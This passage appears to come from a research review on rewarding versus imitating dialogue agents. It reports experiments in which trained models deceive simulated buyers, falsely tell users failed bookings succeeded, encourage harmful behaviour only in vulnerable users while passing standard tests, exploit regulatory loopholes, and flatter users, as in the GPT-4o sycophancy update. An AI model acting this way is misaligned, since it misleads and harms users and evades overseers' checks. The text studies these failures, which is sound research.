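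### Splitting one human score between many turns

After a long conversation, people can say whether they enjoyed it, but they can't easily score every sentence. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) developed GELI, a method that converts one rating of a whole conversation into a reward for each turn. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations averaging 31 minutes, after which each participant rated how positive or negative they had felt.

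The reward model predicts a reward r for each of the speaker's turns, and the predictions should add up to the listener's rating R:

L_total = E[ (R − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ))² ]

This condition leaves the individual rewards almost undetermined. If the rating is 60 and the speaker took 60 turns, a reward of 1 for every turn fits perfectly but gives no guidance about what to say. GELI therefore adds a second loss, which pushes a turn's reward towards 1 if the listener's face showed positive emotion in response and towards 0 if it didn't. Training minimises a weighted average of the two losses. The finished reward model takes only text as input, so PPO can use it to train the policy, Llama 2, without recording a listener's face.

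For the evaluation, crowd workers read a dialogue history and several possible replies, and marked every reply that met each criterion. The table shows how often they marked each source's reply.

| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Positivity | Would talk to again | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 16% | 16% | 17% | 85% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 27% | 28% | 80% |
| Trained on the split rating only | 21% | 16% | 11% | 69% |
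| Trained on facial expressions only | 23% | 25% | 26% | 90% |
| GELI | 40% | 44% | 42% | 81% |

Training on either signal alone made Llama 2 worse on most measures of warmth, while combining them made it clearly better. As in Sotopia-RL, whether reinforcement learning helped or hurt depended on how credit was assigned to individual turns. But Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so some differences between methods may be due to chance.

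No model in the table is a clone of the CANDOR speakers, but the real replies suggest how one would have scored, because a perfect clone would produce replies just like them. The raters rated these replies lowest or nearly lowest on every measure of warmth. This may be partly unfair to the speakers, because the raters never took part in the conversations. In one example, the real reply opens "Uh huh. Yeah. Uh huh. Yeah.", which sounds attentive in a video call but looks empty on the page. GELI's reply agrees warmly and at length, which a person on the other end of the call might have found tiring.

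*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor, LLM-GELI, which replaces the hand-made rule about faces with a language model's judgement. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the whole transcript and divides the rating among the speaker's turns, giving negative amounts to harmful remarks. One version also receives written descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and expression. When a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college, the transcript-only version scored the question as neutral or mildly positive, while the version with descriptions gave it a negative reward, perhaps because the listener looked uncomfortable.

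The rewards this produced added up to the listener's rating much more accurately, with a squared error of 24 compared with 177 for GELI. But the trained policy wasn't clearly better. In new ratings on CANDOR, 21% of raters' judgements favoured talking again to the policy trained with the descriptions, compared with 23% for GELI, 16% for Llama 2 and 8% for the real person. The main advantage is that nobody has to design a rule for interpreting faces.

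On a collection of emotional support conversations, the gains in warmth were larger, but so was the drop in replies that made sense. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* reports that the share of replies marked as positive rose from 17% for Llama 2 to 36%, and the share that raters would talk to again from 17% to 40%, but the share that made sense fell from 92% to 77%. The reward was based on how good people felt after a conversation, and it evidently didn't preserve everything a distressed person needs from a reply.

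### Why human-likeness and effectiveness can favour different methods

Suppose a woman tells a friend she has had a terrible week. The friend can reply in three ways, with the following invented probabilities.

| Reply | How often people give it | Chance that it comforts her |
|---|---|---|
| Says "that's rough" and moves on | 70% | 30% |
| Gives advice | 20% | 20% |
| Asks what happened | 10% | 80% |

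A perfect clone gives these replies as often as people do. It comforts her 33% of the time, and its average log-probability on human replies is −0.80, the highest any model can achieve. A policy trained to comfort her might ask what happened 98% of the time and give each of the other replies 1% of the time. It would comfort her 79% of the time, but its average log-probability on human replies would be −4.15. It would therefore score much worse than the clone on human-likeness, even though it gives only replies that people sometimes give.

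Someone talking to the model might not notice anything odd in a single conversation, but she probably would if it asked the same question every time she mentioned a problem. A blind comparison of single replies can therefore miss a lack of variety that log-probability detects. The models trained by Gandhi and colleagues failed both tests, so always choosing the best human reply can't explain their low log-probabilities.

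The two aims also need different information. Transcripts contain what a model needs to learn how people talk, and a judge's comparison with the human reply is a less accurate substitute for the reply itself. But transcripts often don't record whether the listener felt better or changed their mind. The opinion ratings and the feelings reported after the CANDOR calls do record this, but plain cloning can't use them.

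An agent's effectiveness still depends partly on sounding human. In the 2017 bargaining games, the reinforcement-learning agents' unnatural habits frustrated people, who reached more deals with the behaviour-cloned agent. The simulated partners that agents practise with during reinforcement learning also need to respond as people do, including by being stubborn and giving short answers. Imitation therefore remains useful for building these partners, even when the agent itself learns from rewards.

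## Deception, manipulation and flattery in trained and deployed models

A model rewarded for a sale or a thumbs-up can sometimes earn more reward by lying or flattering, even if nobody intended it to. In laboratory tests, training on such rewards has made previously well-behaved models deceive or manipulate simulated users. Imitation is only a partial safeguard, because a model that copies successful messages also copies any dishonesty that helped them succeed. Companies that train chatbots on users' reactions have measured large gains in engagement, but they report much less about harm and rarely separate the effect of rewards from that of imitation.

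### Measuring deception by what the listener believes

A seller who is asked whether a street is quiet could give the buyer a false impression with a true statement, such as that a good bakery is five minutes away. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares five measures of deception, two of which are based on the listener's beliefs instead of the speaker's words. In one of the paper's tasks, a seller model tries to persuade a buyer model to visit a house that has a garage and a basement but is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood.

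The other tasks were nutrition advice, a charity appeal, and the 2017 game of dividing books, hats and balls. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the conversations.

| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | Share of utterances that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.67 |
| Deception rating | How deceptive the judge finds each utterance, from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |
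| Falsehood count | Share of utterances that contain false information | 0.61 |
| Deceptive regret | How far the listener's beliefs move, in either direction | 0.74 |
| Belief misalignment | How much further from the truth the listener's beliefs end up | 0.79 |

By the deception count, models deceived in about 26% of their turns, even with harmless-looking instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues prefer belief misalignment, which they calculate as

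M = (1/n) · ( Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(end)| − Σᵢ |φᵢ − bᵢ(start)| )

Here φᵢ is 1 if the house has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, bᵢ is the buyer's belief that it does, and n is the number of the seller's utterances. Another language model estimates the buyer's beliefs from the conversation.

Because the formula adds up the errors on all the features, truths can make up for a lie. Suppose the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 about each of the five features, a total error of 2.5. One seller describes two features truthfully and doesn't mention the others, which reduces the error to 1.5. Another describes four truthfully but falsely claims that the street is quiet, which reduces it to 1.0. If both speak equally often, the seller who lied gets the better score, even if the buyer cares mostly about noise.

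The scores are also more useful for comparing models than as rates of deception. The formula gives a negative number when a conversation leaves the buyer better informed, and the researchers then convert the results to a scale from 0 to 1. If that conversion is linear, 0.5 means no net change. Models without instructions to deceive averaged 0.41, which would mean that their listeners ended up slightly better informed on average.

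### Training a more honest seller

For the house task, Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. Some versions used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from good and bad examples that needn't be paired. The honesty reward rose as belief misalignment fell.

| Training of the seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
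| None (base model) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction tuning | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Cloning | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Cloning of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, honesty reward only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both rewards | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, honesty reward | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, honesty reward | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline 77.6% reduction in belief misalignment from PPO is relative to the instruction-tuned model, which scored worse than the base model. The reduction is 70% relative to the behaviour-cloned model and 56% relative to the model cloned from filtered conversations. The filtered clone also kept its task reward at 0.52, while every version trained with KTO, REINFORCE or PPO fell to about 0.40. It did better than all three KTO versions on both belief misalignment and task reward. PPO produced the most honest seller, but filtered imitation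 made the model more honest with no apparent loss of task reward.

This experiment can't show whether pursuing a sale makes a model deceptive. The version trained only on the task reward should have tested this, but training failed to improve its task reward, which fell from 0.52 to 0.40, and its misalignment hardly changed. The honesty reward may not have caused the lower task reward of the honest versions, since the version trained without it lost just as much.

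PPO's result may also be too favourable, because the same measure served as both the reward and the test. The trained seller could have learned to volunteer facts around an occasional lie. Human ratings of its conversations would help show whether it did.

Standard post-training, which usually combines imitation with learning from human preferences, increased deception in one task and reduced it in another. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters sold the house, its instruction-tuned version scored 0.67 for deception and its base version 0.20. When it gave nutrition advice, the tuned version scored 0.33 and the base version 0.52. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that base models may not engage enough with the strategic side of selling to mislead anyone. Instructing the tuned model to be truthful did not reduce its deception on the house task, where it scored 0.75.

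### Learning which users to manipulate

An earlier experiment tested more directly whether rewards can teach harmful tactics. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on feedback from users simulated by a language model, which rated replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, then updated the model with KTO. Before this training, the model behaved properly in almost every situation they tested.

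Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight or a hotel, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and gave low ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft and gave high ratings to encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them and to offer practical advice.

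Most real users would probably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second test with a mixed population. Background notes portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and suggested that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when nothing explicitly stated that a user was gullible.

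Ordinary testing would easily miss a model like this. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the bad advice. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, because it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

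The researchers instructed simulated users to reward bad advice and made every booking fail, and they acknowledge that parts of the design are unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would reward such behaviour, but it does show that a model can find those who would, even if they are rare, and that a good average rating doesn't rule this out.

The result also didn't depend on KTO. In preliminary work, Williams and colleagues used filtered self-training, with no negative examples, and the model learned similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably.

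### Copying the messages that win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when models compete for customers, voters and attention. The title refers to competitors who each gain by giving up something they all value. Both of the study's training methods were supervised, although many people cite it as evidence about reinforcement learning.

A model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, two campaign statements for a real candidate, or two social media posts about a news article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. One method then trained the model to imitate the message that the majority chose, including the reasoning it had written beforehand. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The model was instructed to stay truthful throughout.

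El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for harmful content. The table shows how often GPT-4o found any before and after the simpler kind of training.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
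| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The 57% relative rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation is about five more pitches in a thousand. The trained Qwen model also made almost no commercial gain, winning only 50.08% of its contests with the original. On social media, the trained Llama model became more popular and less likely to spread disinformation. The paper's best-known comparison, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines the sales result of one training method with the deception result of the other.

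The checks are also open to doubt because El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on only 20 messages for each kind of harm, too few to detect an error rate of 1% or 2%. They also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Averaged over models and methods, sales misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but campaign disinformation did not increase and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

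Imitating selected outputs can make a model more dishonest, even if the audience only slightly prefers dishonest pitches and nobody rewards lying directly. Suppose 1% of pitches contain a lie, and a lying pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If a developer always keeps the winner of two pitches, 1.2% of the winners contain a lie. A model trained to match these winners exactly will lie in 1.2% of its pitches. After ten rounds of selection and training, it will lie in almost 6%.

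This explains only part of what El and Zou found. Choosing the winner of two posts can at most double the share of false ones, but disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by a factor of 2.4, so fine-tuning must have changed the model in some other way too. Perhaps the audience liked posts with specific details, so the model learned to supply more of them and got some wrong. In one example, a model trained with the second method gave a bombing's death toll as 80, while the article put it at 78 or more. The experiment didn't include a model trained on randomly chosen posts, which would have helped to separate the effect of competition from that of fine-tuning.

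El and Zou also tested one case with real people. Participants chose the trained Llama model's product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% with simulated customers. This doesn't show that participants preferred the false claims.

### Loopholes in social rules

Rewards can also lead a model to tactics that follow the rules but defeat their purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities or companies had later closed. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model the original rules, with the loopholes still open, and a scoring system. They then trained it to write plans that scored well, without instructing it to look for loopholes.

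In one case, the model had to get an airline passenger to a destination as cheaply as possible. Its plan included "hidden city" tickets, where the passenger books a connecting flight and gets off at the layover. It recommended carry-on luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the final airport. It also warned against linking a frequent flyer account, because that could help the airline notice. The plan used loopholes covered by nine of the ten known fixes.

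In the 32 real cases, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that later fixes had closed, and 91% of its successful strategies matched a known fix. The untrained model found 54% when the researchers sampled it equally often. In the 20 cases set in fictional worlds, the untrained model found more loopholes than the trained one, 61% against 52%. The model therefore had much of the ability to find loopholes before this training, and the scoring system rewarded it for using that ability. Its pretraining data may have included descriptions of the real loopholes.

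The procedure also pushed the model to keep looking for loopholes. Whenever it exploited one, the researchers added a rule against it, and they gave extra reward to plans that beat the previous best score. This resembles a regulator repeatedly closing gaps, but it gives the model a much stronger incentive to find new ones than a single fixed reward would. The later plans often used the same trick but sounded more compliant.

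These results are only indirect evidence about conversation, because the model wrote plans for a simulator and had no partner to persuade or reputation to lose. Liu, Mou and colleagues didn't test the closest social equivalent, which would be an agent that keeps the literal wording of every promise but violates what the other person understood it to mean.

### How far imitation protects against harm

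The best argument for imitation is that it keeps a model close to human conduct. Salespeople seldom lie about whether a booking exists, partly because customers find out and come back. A model trained to imitate their conversations would seldom lie about it either, even though the training data don't include the reason. If a model is instead trained on a reward given at the end of the conversation, the reward leaves out those later consequences and can favour a lie that an experienced salesperson would avoid.

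Plain cloning also reproduces the demonstrator's faults, such as exaggeration and rudeness. In the SOTOPIA-π safety test, the clone used more toxic words than the model it started from. Commercial models are not necessarily honest demonstrators. In the house task, GPT-4o mini scored 0.41 on belief misalignment without any instruction to deceive, almost the same as the base Llama model's 0.42 in the training comparison.

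Behaviour cloning can produce false statements even when the demonstrator is honest. For example, a model trained to imitate house sellers who know their properties may mention a new roof without knowing whether the house it is selling has one.

The effect of imitation therefore depends heavily on which conversations developers choose. Filtering made Abdulhai and colleagues' clone more honest, while El and Zou's models became less honest on most measures when they imitated winners. Developers who want to keep successful conversations and remove dishonest ones need a way to recognise dishonesty, as do developers who use rewards.

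### Honesty terms, extra rewards and anchors

The house task showed that an honesty reward can change behaviour. But that task was unusually easy to score because the researchers had a complete list of five facts about the house, and few real conversations come with such a list. A scorer can't penalise a false promise without information about what the speaker intends to do, or a feigned preference without information about what the speaker wants.

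Blocking one tactic can also encourage another. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model then learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This still avoided admitting the error, but the filter was less likely to flag it as harmful. Filtering often reduced harm in the other tasks, but none of the four versions tested was consistently the best.

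They also mixed general safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour towards vulnerable users fell only slightly. The model did score better on the standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was under control.

Adding more social dimensions to the reward protects only what those dimensions measure. Sotopia-RL's model, for example, became worse at keeping secrets, which none of its rewards covered. A relationship reward could also encourage flattery, since a flattered partner may feel closer to the speaker. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression, in which different behaviours can receive the same score and training tends to find whichever is easiest to produce. If a warm reply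 scores equally well whether or not it is honest, the reward does not encourage honesty.

As the theory predicts, anchors make a tactic less attractive only if the original model seldom used it. Liu, Mou and colleagues tried a KL penalty in three of their simulated institutions, and it made little difference to how many loopholes the model found. This isn't surprising, since the untrained model could already find over half of them. The most effective training defence they tried was making the model's sampling less varied, which reduced the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57% but also limits the model's ability to discover legitimate strategies. Heavier penalties in the scoring system mostly delayed the discovery of the first loophole.

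None of these experiments combined all the remedies. Rewarding honesty, varying the tests and keeping the model close to a clone trained on carefully filtered demonstrations might work better together than separately. But each depends on someone recognising the harmful behaviour beforehand, in order to score it, test for it or remove it from the demonstrations.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

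The best-documented failure in a deployed chatbot happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

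A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trained such updates. It first fine-tuned a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

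A small change in how reward signals are weighted can make a model more flattering. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the predicted user rating is 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. The honest reply has the higher total as long as the user rating makes up less than a third of the reward. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common wherever the same trade-off applies. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

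OpenAI's explanation is also an inference. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and memory of earlier conversations, and called its account an "early assessment". It reported no test of the same update without the user ratings. It did observe that thumbs-up data can favour agreeable replies, and its account fits the laboratory results of Williams and colleagues. But the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from rewarding user ratings, or whether the imitation stage contributed.

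Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The good user results were part of the problem, because they came from the same kind of short-term approval that the new reward encouraged. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when user tests looked good.

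### Rewarding people for staying

Some companies have optimised chatbots directly for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on Chai, an app where people talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained a reward model on users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, typically four, and sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

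In live tests, this method made the average conversation up to 70% longer than with the same chatbot without a reward model. It also increased retention, the share of users who later came back, by more than 30%. As in the British persuasion experiments, the reward model only selected replies, and the chatbot itself was not trained with reinforcement learning.

Irvine and colleagues trained the underlying chatbot by behaviour cloning on novels and other literature, because they had found that fine-tuning on standard dialogue collections made it bland. Imitation had therefore already made the chatbot more dramatic before the company introduced any reward. The experiments didn't measure effects on users' wellbeing. The researchers assumed that people talk for longer when they enjoy a conversation, but people may also stay because they are lonely, worried or arguing.

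*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each development cycle combined supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Meta released eight versions to the public between July 2024 and April 2025, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long comparisons with the existing model. The largest increases were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how deeply they engaged.

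Meta was cautious about rewarding users' reactions directly. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. Nie and colleagues found signals from live users too noisy, so they used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help choose examples for imitation. They also removed comparisons in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to prefer longer messages or more emojis.

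These precautions address errors in predicting engagement, but not whether more engagement is good for the user, and a seven-day comparison can't detect dependence that develops over months. The live comparisons also tested each new model as a whole, so they can't show whether imitation, DPO or reinforcement learning produced the gain in engagement. During the same development period, the share of instructions that characters followed rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so some of the extra engagement may have come from characters behaving as their creators intended.

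Records of harmful conversations give reason to worry about rewarding models for longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as many messages, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue for longer when the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, claimed to be sentient or told users that their ideas had great significance.

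A reward for conversation length could therefore reinforce such remarks, even if nobody at the company wanted them. But this is an inference from a correlation. People who are already attached to a chatbot may both receive more romantic messages and talk for longer, and the researchers didn't train a model on conversation length to test this.

*SAGE* (2026) describes a live mental-health chatbot whose developers measured engagement and flattery separately. They tested different prompts, without changing the model's weights, to find those that brought more users back the next day. One variant, intended to make the chatbot briefer, had acceptable retention but about five times as much sycophancy as the version it was compared with. The developers rejected it because their rules barred any variant that was less safe or more sycophantic, however well it retained users.

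Over eight rounds of selection, sycophancy in the chosen variants stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% of messages. A large enough gain in retention can outweigh a sycophancy penalty in the reward, but not a strict limit of this kind. The limit requires a separate measurement of flattery, which OpenAI's release process lacked in April 2025.
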